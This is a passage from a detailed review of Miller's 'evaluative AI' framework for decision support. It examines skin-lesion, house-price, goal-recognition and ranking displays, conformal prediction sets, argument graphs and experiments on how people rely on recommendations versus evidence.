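- **Understanding:** knowing how and why the aid works, and when it fails.

He then scored five kinds of aid. An interpretable model, in his table, is one simple enough for people to read directly.

| Aid | Options | Possibilities | Judgement | Value | Trade-offs | Understanding |
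|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Recommendation with explanation | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Recommendation from an interpretable model | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Cognitive forcing | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Evaluative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

"Partly" under possibilities and judgement means that the aid covers only the recommended option. Miller assigned the scores by argument, and some are debatable. For example, he gives cognitive forcing partial credit for options because it forces people to think of them, but he gives evaluative AI full credit for the same stated reason.

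Miller's criteria don't show that an aid should withhold its answer. A program that lists the three likeliest diagnoses with their probabilities, shows the evidence for and against each, and recommends one would score as well as evaluative AI on every criterion. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones came close to this design in 1984 with their balance sheet for ulcers. The criteria therefore support showing evidence on every option, but Miller's case for leaving out the answer depends on two further claims, that a named answer makes people fixate on it and that people should control which options they examine.

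### Following the way people reason

Miller bases the claim about control on Peirce's account of abduction and on the psychologist Gary Klein's Data/Frame theory, which Klein and his colleagues built from studies of expert decision makers. A frame is a person's working account of a situation, such as "this is heart failure". The data are her observations and what she infers from them using the frame. The frame guides what she looks for, and what she finds leads her to adjust or abandon it. For example, a doctor who is considering heart failure asks whether the man has gained weight, and his steady weight counts against her frame. According to Miller, Klein's experts used intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few likely frames and then examined them one by one, and the good experts looked for evidence both for and against each frame.

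In Miller's view, a doctor who is given a recommendation has to explain the program's answer as well as the man's breathlessness. Most explanation methods help her understand the program's reasoning, whereas evidence for and against an embolism helps her understand the patient's condition. But that evidence also comes from a model. If the program lists a fast heart rate in favour of embolism, the doctor still has to decide whether to believe it.

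Miller also warns against designing aids to suppress intuition. Some researchers had blamed fast, intuitive thinking for people's neglect of explanations. In response, he cites a study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition did significantly better than deliberate hypothesis testing. This result is also a problem for his own proposal, but Klein's theory offers a possible solution, in which intuition supplies the candidate hypotheses and slower thinking checks them. An aid based on that theory would help mainly with the checking.

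Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, compares the proposal with an earlier framework by Danding Wang and colleagues, who favoured reasoning forward from the available information to a hypothesis over starting with a hypothesis and seeking to confirm it. A recommendation encourages people to seek confirmation because it supplies the starting hypothesis. But a doctor using evaluative AI also starts with a hypothesis if she picks embolism and then asks for the evidence. The safeguard is the column of evidence against embolism, which helps only if she reads it.

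### Seven skin conditions, three in bold

Miller illustrates the framework with a sketch of an interface for diagnosing skin lesions. It uses the seven categories of a 2018 public challenge, in which programs classified close-up images of the skin: melanoma, common moles, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage), benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. The program filters out four as unlikely and puts melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis in bold. The doctor opens basal cell carcinoma and sees:

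| Evidence for basal cell carcinoma | Evidence against |
|---|---|
| The lesion is on the back | Its shape is asymmetric |
| Its colour | It itches |
| Scarring | Its colour changed recently |
| It sometimes bleeds | |

She can then open another condition, and she makes the decision herself. Miller chose the three conditions for illustration and notes that actinic keratosis would be unlikely to appear beside the other two. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) later implemented the idea in software for skin images.

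The sketch leaves out the strength of each finding, the starting odds and the alternative that each hypothesis is compared with, all of which earlier designers had learned to include. Asymmetry and a recent change of colour are well-known warning signs of melanoma, so they probably count against basal cell carcinoma mainly in comparison with melanoma. A doctor would have to open both conditions to discover that. Miller's framework allows a direct comparison of two hypotheses, and his research agenda includes weights for the evidence and measures of its uncertainty.

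### Where Miller would use it, and his own objections

Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may be better when little is at stake, time is short or an organisation makes large numbers of decisions. The breathless man is a borderline case. A mistake could kill him and the doctor is accountable, but emergency departments see breathless patients all the time and she may have only a few minutes.

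Miller calls it a very real risk that people who ignore recommendations and explanations will ignore evidence too. He had seen many expert board gamers with an AI assistant engage with neither its recommendations nor its explanations. He replies that evaluative AI gives people more control and follows a process they would naturally follow anyway.

That reply assumes that people neglect explanations because they come in the wrong form. Kornowicz cites a different account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people weigh the effort of checking the machine against the benefit and may rationally decide not to check. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, giving people control will help only where checking takes little effort or mistakes have serious consequences. In early tests, participants in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) concentrated on the evidence, but Kornowicz's participants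 engaged with it only superficially.

Miller also concedes that his aids are unlikely to reduce mental effort, because a recommendation leaves a person with less to consider. He replies that a shortlist and well-ordered evidence still take less effort than having no aid. But a designer usually has to choose between evaluative AI and a recommendation, and evaluative AI takes more effort. Miller thinks the extra effort may be worthwhile. He predicts that people in experiments will opt for less work and get worse results, which makes users' ratings a poor test of the proposal.

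### Whether a shortlist is already a recommendation

*A Beautiful Mind (2025)* describes Miller's approach as "pre-conclusive", because people use the machine while reasoning and draw the conclusion themselves. However, the shortlist of three skin conditions already contains the conclusion that the other four are unlikely.

Miller suggests highlighting every option whose probability is close enough to that of the most likely one, perhaps without showing the probabilities. Suppose the program highlights any condition with at least a fifth of the top condition's probability. If it gives basal cell carcinoma 50%, melanoma 25%, actinic keratosis 15% and the rest 2.5% each, the doctor sees three highlighted names. If it gives another patient's lesion a 93% probability of being a common mole and 4% of being melanoma, only the mole is highlighted, which amounts to a recommendation. The doctor can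 also infer the program's confidence from the length of the list.

The second patient has a one in 25 chance of melanoma, which can be fatal, but the display gives the doctor no reason to open the melanoma entry. A filter that uses only probabilities ignores how bad it would be to miss each condition. Miller gave his own framework no credit on the "value" criterion, which covers this harm.

A good shortlist can produce much of the improvement attributed to the evidence. Someone guessing among seven conditions is right 14% of the time. If a list of three contains the right answer in 95% of cases, someone guessing from it is right about 32% of the time without reading any evidence. In the other 5% of cases, anyone who stays within the list must be wrong, so people can over-rely on a shortlist too. Kornowicz mentions an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which shortlists improved people's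 accuracy at classifying images. The researchers used conformal prediction, a method that sizes each list so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Researchers can attribute an improvement to the evidence only if a comparison group gets the same shortlist without the evidence.

Bold type may also influence people more than its designer intends. Radiologists in Fogliato's study reported abnormalities far more often when the program's probability was just high enough to trigger a red triangle. But a doctor shown three highlighted diagnoses still has to choose, so a shortlist probably causes less fixation than a single answer.

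Miller has since supported going further than a shortlist and ranking all the hypotheses. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with a network in which each item supports or attacks others, and each item and link has a numerical strength. In their example, symptoms bear on diagnoses, and diagnoses bear on treatments. The calculation gives antiviral drugs and antibiotics a strength of 0.40 each and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, 0.31. They claim several advantages over weights of evidence, including that the network can represent hypotheses that affect other hypotheses, and that a doctor who disagrees can change a number or add evidence and see the ranking change.

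Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's "preferences", given the evidence, and "not as a final decision". A recommendation isn't a final decision either, since the doctor can reject it. In 2023 Miller counted ranked lists as a form of recommendation and warned that printing probabilities might make people fixate on the most likely option. The 2026 example doesn't show this problem because it has a tie, whereas usually one hypothesis will come first. Yin and colleagues also say it is unclear whether existing methods keep the ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly. In their example, a small change could break the tie.

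Being able to contest a ranking is an improvement over getting only a recommendation. But Miller promised a different benefit in 2023, that the doctor would have no machine opinion to follow or reject.

### What the anaesthesia residents did

Miller relies on Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists to support showing people the evidence against a hypothesis. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) reports the study's figures. In a simulation, 39 advanced trainees each took over the anaesthetic of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her oxygen level began to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could each explain the fall, but there was evidence against every explanation except a plug of mucus partly blocking the breathing tube. Rudolph sorted the trainees into four groups based on what they said and did.

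| Group | Trainees | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Treatment steps per diagnosis | Times they considered their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The vagabonds, who jumped from one diagnosis to the next, outnumbered the fixated trainees and did no better. This counts against an aid that lays out the evidence for every possible diagnosis at once. But the successful trainees also considered several diagnoses, five on average, and differed from the vagabonds mainly by pursuing each one further. The results favour a short list of hypotheses, each thoroughly tested, which is closer to Miller's three bold names than to a full display or a critique of the doctor's single choice.

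Morrison and colleagues then built a computer model of a doctor who compares a leading diagnosis with one alternative. They rejected the idea that she weighs every hypothesis at once. They also rejected Klein's earlier model, in which she considers one at a time, as better suited to experts who recognise the pattern and to situations where testing is costly. In their model, the more plausible she finds her diagnosis, the less weight she gives to new signs. When this effect was strong, the simulated doctor never left her first, wrong diagnosis. When it was weak, she reached the right diagnosis but dropped it before enough evidence had come in. A moderate effect led her to the right diagnosis. Morrison and colleagues concluded that "some fixation-like activity is needed", and warned that training people to avoid fixation might produce more vagabonds. Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll published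 a version of the theory the following year in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009).

The model was designed to reproduce the four groups, and Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that other settings could do the same. Rudolph had also grouped the trainees by their behavior, so some of the differences in the table result from that grouping. A trainee who thought of the mucus plug early would have had good reason to keep pursuing it.

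The study fits Miller's proposal poorly in two other ways. The trainees had to act to get evidence, for example by putting something down the breathing tube to see whether it was blocked. Miller's skin example displays findings already collected and has nothing like QMR's list of what to check next. The trainees were also under time pressure from a falling oxygen level, whereas Miller reserves evaluative AI for people with time to explore.

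### The user's hypothesis first

The form of cognitive forcing that asks people to answer first also begins with their own hypothesis. Miller calls it Bluster with a pause before he states his opinion. Its explanations cover only the machine's answer, so a doctor who chose embolism learns that the program's answer is heart failure and why, but gets no assessment of embolism. Evaluative AI would show her the evidence for and against her own choice. That might help with a problem seen in Fogliato's study, where radiologists seldom revised an answer they had already given.

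Miller also claims that evaluative AI keeps the benefits of cognitive forcing and adds control. Those benefits were modest, and whether they carry over depends on the design. In the skin example, the program influences the doctor by showing her three names in bold before she has committed to anything. If the designer hides the shortlist until she answers, she loses suggestions that might have brought a missed disease to mind. Miller's research agenda includes a compromise in which the doctor chooses first and the program offers its most likely options only if its assessment conflicts strongly with hers. This closely resembles the critiquing systems of the 1980s and, like them, would reveal the program's answer.

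Giving a doctor control has a drawback when she already favours a hypothesis, because she may not look at the others. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), which criticises chat interfaces for data analysis, describes users who ask for elaborations that confirm what they think. It recommends putting competing hypotheses on the screen, where contrary evidence is easy to find. Prudence supplies contrary evidence only on the hypotheses the doctor raises. A doctor who opens heart failure and sees three findings for it and one against may never open embolism, where the recent operation is listed. A designer could make the system open the strongest rival automatically, but the doctor would lose some of the control that Miller wants her to have.

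### A change in the case for evaluative AI

In 2023 Miller argued that evaluative AI would improve decisions by reducing over-reliance and under-reliance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) makes a different case, based on an experiment in which people performed equally well with recommendation-driven and hypothesis-driven aids. However, those who received recommendations needed less evidence before reaching a judgement, so their mistakes were distributed differently. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, and want researchers to prioritise how people decide and whether their standards of evidence stay stable.

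Whether a lower standard of evidence does harm depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A doctor who needs less evidence before suspecting melanoma will order more unnecessary biopsies but miss fewer cancers, which many patients would accept. But it is dangerous for her to need less evidence before calling a lesion harmless. Benk and Miller's argument is strongest when the person hasn't chosen the lower standard and doesn't know about it, because she then can't correct for it.

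## Systems built to show evidence for each hypothesis, 2023–2026

Miller sketched an interface but did not specify how a program should produce the evidence it shows. Several groups, some of which included Miller, have since built programs that produce this evidence. They work on tables of numbers, photographs, movements on a map and rankings of people, and most of them calculate weights of evidence. Two other approaches, prediction sets and argument graphs, do not use those weights. Prediction sets shorten the list of hypotheses without choosing one, and argument graphs calculate how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis.

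### Discounting a feature of a house

Le and colleagues used house sales in Ames, Iowa, keeping 640 houses in each of three price classes so that each hypothesis (low, medium or high) starts with the same odds. They used six features: construction quality, age, location, fireplaces, kitchen quality and central air conditioning. For each feature and class, the program fits a bell curve to the training houses. A house's age of 50 years counts towards "low" if the curve for low-priced houses is higher at 50 years than the average of the other two curves. The ratio of the two heights gives the weight of that evidence.

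Le and colleagues tested a display in an experiment where members of the public judged house prices. The display shows the house's features and the weight of each one for all three price classes, but not the model's prediction.

A user may think that a feature with a large weight is irrelevant. Le and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each weight by a factor:

total weight = factor 1 × weight 1 + factor 2 × weight 2 + …

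Le and colleagues give the example of a clinician looking at a skin image in which dense hair has a high weight. Suppose the evidence for melanoma is +5 decibans from irregular colour, +7 from the hair and −8 from a symmetrical shape, a total of +4. If she ignores the hair, its +7 is multiplied by a factor of 0 and the total falls to −3. If she half believes that the hair matters, a factor of 0.5 gives a total of +0.5. Le and colleagues use the factor to describe how she weighs the evidence, so she has to do this arithmetic in her head.

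Discounting works well for hair, which has nothing to do with cancer, but it is riskier for features of houses. Le and colleagues classed fireplaces as unimportant, yet a fireplace may still be good evidence of a high price if expensive houses usually have one. A buyer who gives it a factor of 0 because she wouldn't use it loses information about the house's sale price.

### Visual concepts in a skin image

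*Visual Evaluative AI* applies the same weights to photographs. Single pixels make poor evidence, so the software first looks for visual patterns, called concepts, such as regular pigmentation. Its web application, EvaSkan, covers the seven skin conditions in Miller's sketch.

1. The user uploads a close-up image of the skin, or picks one of three examples, and selects a diagnosis.
2. A neural network trained on skin images converts the picture into 2,048 numbers, and the program looks for concepts in them.
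3. The program calculates how far each concept counts for or against the selected diagnosis.
4. The screen shows the concepts with their weights, and the user can select another diagnosis or decide.

EvaSkan finds concepts in two ways. In the supervised method, people name the concepts. The skin images had no concept labels, so the researchers trained the program on another collection, using 50 images that showed each of 12 concepts and 50 that did not. The user then sees a name, such as "Regular Pigmentation", beside each weight. In the unsupervised method, the program compresses the network's numbers into a few recurring patterns and labels them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on. To show what a feature means, it marks the feature on the user's image and on five training images.

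Named concepts are quicker to read, but the program can find only the ones on its list. Unnamed features can reveal a pattern that the network uses and doctors have no word for, but the user has to work out the pattern from six pictures and may guess wrong.

The researchers tested the models on 140 images, 20 of each condition. They reported the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most cases of a condition and rarely reports it when it is absent. The table gives the average F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, over 20 runs for three standard networks.

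| Network | Original network | Unnamed features with weights of evidence | Named concepts with weights of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 73.1 |
| ResNeXt50 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet152 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 74.1 |

Scores typically varied by 5 to 8 points between runs, so most of these differences mean little. With ResNeXt50, seven unnamed features were enough to match the original network, and adding more did not help. A display of seven or eight items, short enough for a doctor to read in full, therefore loses almost no accuracy.

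*Visual Evaluative AI* treats these scores as a sign that the evidence is accurate. They show only that the model usually picks the right condition, which it could do partly by relying on something irrelevant, such as hair. It picks the wrong condition in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, and its weights will then tend to favour the wrong diagnosis too. The software's first paper left gathering skin specialists' opinions to later work.

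The starting odds are also missing. The researchers trained the models on 1,000 images of each of the seven conditions, including some altered copies, so the odds of any one condition in the training set were 1 to 6. The original collection of 10,015 images has 75 of dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, so its odds there are about 1 to 133. If a clinic's patients matched that collection, a doctor who treated the seven conditions as equally likely would overstate the odds of dermatofibroma by about 13 decibans.

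### Where a car or a ship is heading

*A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) deals with evidence that arrives over time. Goal recognition means inferring someone's intentions from their actions. In the paper's example, the hypotheses are that a car is going to a supermarket, a gas station or a park.

Their method needs the possible goals, the moves seen so far and a probability for each goal after each move, which any goal-recognition program can supply. The one they used works out the best route to each goal, and then the best route that includes the moves already seen. The closer the two routes are, the more probable the goal. The car's first two moves fit all three destinations. It then turns right, away from the park (moves 3 and 4), and drives past the turning for the gas station (moves 5 and 6). The paper gives these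 weights, on its own logarithmic scale:

| Goal | Moves 1 and 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0 | −0.33 | −0.56 | −0.67 | −0.76 |
| Gas station | 0 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Supermarket | 0 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

To keep the display short, the program picks at most one move for and one against each goal. It picks the move with the highest weight in favour and the move where the weight fell most against. The user learns that move 3 counts against the park, move 4 supports the gas station, and move 6 counts against the gas station but supports the supermarket.

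Choosing the supporting move by its weight is questionable. Each weight in the table reflects all the evidence up to that point, so the last move often has the highest weight even if it added little. Move 6 raised the supermarket's weight by 0.13, but move 5 raised it by 0.25 and so tells the user more about where the driver was going. Choosing the move with the largest rise would fix this, and the program already chooses the opposing move by the largest drop.

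Alshehri and colleagues tested the display on 275 people recruited online. In six scenarios about detecting illegal fishing, participants judged which of three ports a vessel was heading for and whether to send the Coast Guard. One group saw the program's answer with an explanation, another saw probabilities for every port with an explanation, and the third saw the evidence for and against each port. The program was right half the time.

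With two tasks in six scenarios, there were twelve comparisons of Brier scores with each of the other displays.

| Evidence display compared with | Significantly better | Significantly worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Probabilities and explanation | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The paper reports better decisions in complex scenarios. That holds for predicting the port, where the evidence display beat the plain answer in three of the four hard scenarios but did worse in both easy ones. Results for sending the Coast Guard followed no clear pattern. When predicting the port, people who saw the evidence over-relied less but under-relied more. They finished faster than people who saw probabilities. Alshehri and colleagues suspect that these participants did not examine every option and used the evidence to confirm what they already thought.

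When a program is wrong half the time, any display that makes people follow it less has an advantage. With a more accurate program, the same drop in agreement would lose more right answers than it gained.

### Two candidates for one interview

In a ranking, unlike a diagnosis, the order affects everyone on the list. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, built a display for comparing any two entries in a ranking (*Evaluative Item-Contrastive Explanations in Rankings*, 2024). It gives the reasons why the higher entry is ahead, as a usual explanation would, and also the reasons in favour of the lower one.

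The program first finds the differences between the two entries, then decides which entry each difference favours, sorts the differences by importance and selects the ones to show. With a model that adds up weighted features, one formula covers the first three steps:

contribution = feature's weight in the model × (first entry's value − second entry's value)

A positive result favours the first entry, a negative one favours the second, and the size gives the importance. Castelnovo and colleagues tried it on records of 215 students at an Indian university, with a model that predicted who would find a job. They compared the candidates in fifth and sixth place, which matters if an employer has five interviews to give. The fifth had better school marks, while the sixth had a better degree mark and work experience. The screen shows these differences as bars, above a list of the characteristics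 in favour of each candidate and a reminder that the recruiter can change the order.

The text deliberately leaves out numbers, on the view that people handle probabilities badly. But the numbers would help the recruiter here. The model gave the two candidates probabilities of 99.4% and 98.7%. The ratio of their odds is about 2.2, or 3.5 decibans, which counts as "not significant" on the seven-step scale for weights of evidence. She sees that the candidates rank fifth and sixth and that one of them gets an interview, but not that the model can hardly separate them. Castelnovo and colleagues did not run any tests with recruiters.

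### Lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

A prediction set is a model's list of possible answers. It gives no evidence for or against them, but it can serve as Miller's shortlist of hypotheses. Miller left the shortlist's cut-off to the designer, whereas conformal prediction sets it from the model's past performance.

Suppose a designer wants lists that contain the right answer 90% of the time and has 99 past cases with known answers. She scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction. She then takes the 90th lowest score. If it is 0.88, the program will list every answer with a probability above 12%. With that cut-off, the two lesions in the earlier shortlist example would again get lists of three conditions and one condition.

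The method works with any classifier, even one whose probabilities are badly wrong, as long as new cases resemble the past ones. But the 90% is an average over all cases. If 95% of lesions are moles and 5% are melanomas, lists that include the right answer for 92% of moles and only 52% of melanomas still meet the 90% target.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with online participants on three tasks: naming objects photographed from awkward angles, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. Some people had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often. People could always choose an answer not on the list.

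In all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown the top three answers. The sets averaged 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 answers, and a longer set indicated that the model was uncertain. The sets did not always make people faster than they were without help.

The trial had no group that saw only a single recommendation, so it cannot show whether a list is better than a single recommendation. The lists often had only one answer, which made them recommendations too. Lists for the photographs averaged 1.68 answers, so at least 32% of them had a single answer, unless some were empty.

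Conformal prediction also doesn't tell the user what to do with its list, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use one is not well defined. A doctor who reads "melanoma, actinic keratosis" doesn't know whether the program rated one ten times as likely as the other, or what to do if she favours a condition that isn't listed. According to Cresswell and colleagues, other researchers have proposed requiring experts to choose from the list, which would stop her from correcting its omissions.

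### Argument graphs

The argument graph that Yin and colleagues proposed in 2026 has a node for every hypothesis and every piece of evidence. Each node has an initial weight between 0 and 1 for how plausible it is before anything else is considered. Links between nodes, including those between two pieces of evidence, either support or attack, and each link has its own weight between 0 and 1. A formula combines these weights into a final strength for each hypothesis, which determines its rank.

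*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) sets out several of these formulas. The following example applies one of them, DF-QuAD, to a small part of the breathless man's case, using invented numbers.

| Node | Initial weight | Link to embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.5 | – |
| Recent operation | 1.0 | Supports, 0.6 |
| Swelling in both legs | 1.0 | Attacks, 0.3 |

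Each finding's effect is its strength times the weight of its link, so the operation contributes 0.6 and the swelling 0.3. The balance is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Because this is positive, the weight of embolism moves 30% of the way from its initial value towards 1, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. A negative balance would have moved it towards 0 in the same way.

The doctor may know that the patient had only minor eye surgery, which hardly raises the risk of a clot. She can contest the result by lowering the strength of that link to 0.1. The balance becomes −0.2, and the score for embolism drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. Everyone can see which number she changed. If the system had given only a recommendation, she could have ignored it but not corrected it.

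When several findings support or oppose a hypothesis, DF-QuAD's balance equals MYCIN's original certainty factor, so it shares the fault that one strong finding against the hypothesis can cancel most of the effect of many findings for it.

Another formula, quadratic energy, adds up the effects and then shrinks small totals, so the 0.3 becomes about 0.08 and embolism gets 0.54. If the graph also includes worsening heart failure, with an initial weight of 0.60 and nothing linked to it, DF-QuAD ranks embolism first and quadratic energy ranks heart failure first from the same evidence.

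Yin and colleagues list principles that a good ranking should satisfy. For example, adding support for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and two hypotheses with the same evidence should tie. Both formulas in the example satisfy the first of these, so the principles don't determine which ranking to believe. Data could settle the question if the link strengths were measurable, but nobody can check a strength of 0.6 by counting patients, as they could a likelihood ratio of 4.

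In the 2025 paper, the user can also contest a result by stating the strength she wants for a hypothesis. An algorithm then adjusts the links step by step until the graph produces that strength. To bring embolism to 0.80, for example, it could raise the operation's link from 0.6 to 0.9. This shows a doctor what she would have to believe for embolism to be that likely, and she may find that she doesn't believe it. It also lets a doctor who has already made up her mind get numbers to match. The paper tested the algorithm on artificial graphs, not with users.

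Yin and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that their plan assumes someone has already built the graph correctly, which is the hard part. They hope language models will help extract the arguments. They also warn that people could contest in bad faith by adding misleading evidence, and suggest giving some contributors more weight.

### Whether a ranking brings the recommendation back

In 2023, Miller counted ranked lists as recommendations, and a list with embolism at 0.65 and heart failure at 0.60 does favour embolism. Castelnovo and colleagues cite research on position bias, the tendency to examine and choose items near the top of a list more often, even when the ranking system is unreliable. To counter this, they added the case for the lower-ranked item but still showed the ranking.

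The displays without a ranking reveal the model's favourite as well, only less directly.

| Display | How a user can find the model's favourite |
|---|---|
| House prices | Add up the weights for each price class |
| EvaSkan | Select all seven diagnoses in turn and compare them |
| Car or ship | Look for the goal with evidence for it and none against |
| Prediction set | Read the list, when it has one entry |

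A doctor who has to open seven diagnoses to find the one the system rates highest will see at least some evidence on the way, evidence that a doctor given a ranking can skip. But the ranking can show her a disease she had not thought of.

A designer could keep the graph and hide the final strengths. The doctor would then see that the operation supports embolism at 0.6 and the swelling attacks it at 0.3, and could still change either number. Or the designer could explain only the difference in strength between two hypotheses that the doctor chooses. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) does this by calculating how much each argument contributes to the strength of each hypothesis and subtracting one contribution from the other. It includes a case study in healthcare but doesn't test whether this helps people understand the graphs. Both options still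 involve arithmetic. Without the final strengths, the doctor has to combine the links in her head, and with more than a few findings she will probably do it less consistently than the formula.

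## Experiments with lay participants, 2024–2026

Between 2024 and 2026, three experiments with members of the public compared recommendations with hypothesis-driven support, which gives users evidence without a ranking and leaves them to combine it themselves. Le and colleagues found that hypothesis-driven support improved people's judgements. Kornowicz found no improvement, and people who could call up the evidence when they wanted it had the worst average score of his five groups. Benk and Miller found that people were equally accurate with either kind of aid but differed in the mistakes they made.

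### House prices, with a model that was wrong half the time

Le and colleagues asked 302 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to judge the prices of 12 houses in Ames. For each house, participants saw six features and divided 100 points of likelihood among the low, medium and high price classes. They also saw one of three displays, all based on the same weights of evidence:

- **Recommendation:** the model's predicted class, with the weights for and against that class.
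- **Explanation-only:** the same chart of weights, without the name of the class it referred to.
- **Hypothesis-driven:** a menu for viewing the weights for each of the three classes, with no prediction.

The researchers chose six houses that the model classified correctly and six that it got wrong. In each group, the model's confidence was high for three houses and low for the other three. Participants received £4, plus £2 if they got at least nine houses right, so copying the model would not have earned the bonus. They knew that the aid could be wrong, but not how often.

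| Average result | Recommendation | Explanation-only | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when the model was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time taken | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than the other two groups. Its lead over the recommendation group was 0.023, about a third of the typical difference between participants, so the benefit was modest.

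The explanation-only display did badly, although a similar display had been the most successful design in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments on food. The explanations in those experiments pointed to the right plate. Here, a chart might show that construction quality strongly supported "the hypothesis" without showing whether the hypothesis was a low, medium or high price. Participants had to work out which price it was before they could use the evidence. Most ignored the weights and judged the house from its features. Participants rated this display worst for control, difficulty, complexity and trust, and were least keen to use it again.

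Ratings of the other two displays did not differ clearly. Miller had expected people to like evaluative aids less. The ratings don't show this, but each participant saw only one display and so could not compare the displays.

In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained each answer in writing. Le and colleagues ran it separately because having to explain an answer makes people think harder about it. People who saw a recommendation tended to check it against the features, and one overruled the model because they thought it had not accounted for the age of the house. People with the hypothesis-driven display cited the evidence more often than the other groups on ten of the twelve houses. They also noticed when the evidence for two classes was equally mixed, and recognised from this that the model was uncertain, although the display did not state this.

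### Agreement with an answer nobody saw

Le and colleagues label the second row of their results over-reliance and the third under-reliance. Those labels suit the recommendation group, but the other two groups never saw the model's answer, so their figures only measure how often their own answers happened to match it.

Participants in Le and colleagues' study made 53% of the model's mistakes, but the evidence display may have caused much of that or none of it, because no group judged the houses unaided. Someone who guessed among the three classes would give the model's wrong answer a third of the time. If an old house with a poor kitchen sold for a high price, its features would mislead a buyer as easily as a model. In Chen and colleagues' tutoring study, people who saw no labels still made slightly more than half of the machine's mistakes.

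The gap between 74% and 53% is more informative because every group judged the same houses. People who saw the model's answer were much more likely to repeat its mistakes.

### How accurate a model must be for recommendations to win

The averages can also be used to estimate what would happen with a model that was wrong less than half the time.

Compared with recommendations, the hypothesis-driven display reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points (73.9 minus 53.3). It also increased departures from right answers by 6.6 points (24.4 minus 17.8). Each of those departures costs a correct answer. Avoiding a wrong answer gains one only if the person then picks the right class from the two that are left. In the best case for the hypothesis-driven display, this always happens. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the change in correct answers is then:

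gain in percentage points = 20.6 × (1 − *a*) − 6.6 × *a*

The gain is zero when *a* is 20.6 ÷ (20.6 + 6.6), or about 76%. When *a* is higher, recommendations produce more correct answers. If people who avoid the model's mistake only guess between the other two classes, half of the avoided errors become correct answers, and the break-even point drops to about 61%.

| Model is right in | Gain if every avoided error becomes a correct answer | Gain if half do |
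|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | +7.0 points | +1.8 points |
| 60% | +4.3 | +0.1 |
| 75% | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| 85% | −2.5 | −4.1 |

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better model. They might follow its recommendations more once they saw how good they were, which would lower under-reliance and raise over-reliance. The calculation also counts only correct answers, so it misses the part of the hypothesis-driven group's advantage in Brier score that came from being less sure when wrong. Even so, the experiment does not support hiding the answers of a model that is right 90% of the time.

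The same calculation for the explanation-only display gives a break-even point of 46%. Even with a model that was right only half the time, people lost more correct answers by not seeing the label on the chart than they could have gained.

### When all the evidence favours the wrong answer

For one house, every feature counted in favour of "medium", and there was strong evidence against "high". All participants in the written experiment chose "medium", but the correct class was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence.

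The participants had read the display correctly. One worked example in their training was a house whose features all favoured "medium", and the accompanying text said they could therefore be confident in that answer. The display then showed the same pattern for a house where the answer was wrong.

A hypothesis-driven aid can protect people from a model's mistake when the evidence for the true answer still looks fairly strong, because they may then choose that answer. When the model is confidently wrong, the evidence heavily favors the wrong answer, so leaving out the recommendation makes little difference.

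### Estimating strangers' incomes

Kornowicz gave 375 people in Germany a different task in October 2024. They read 20 characteristics of a real person, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person's net income was above the median of €1,615 a month. Kornowicz published the results in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* in 2025.

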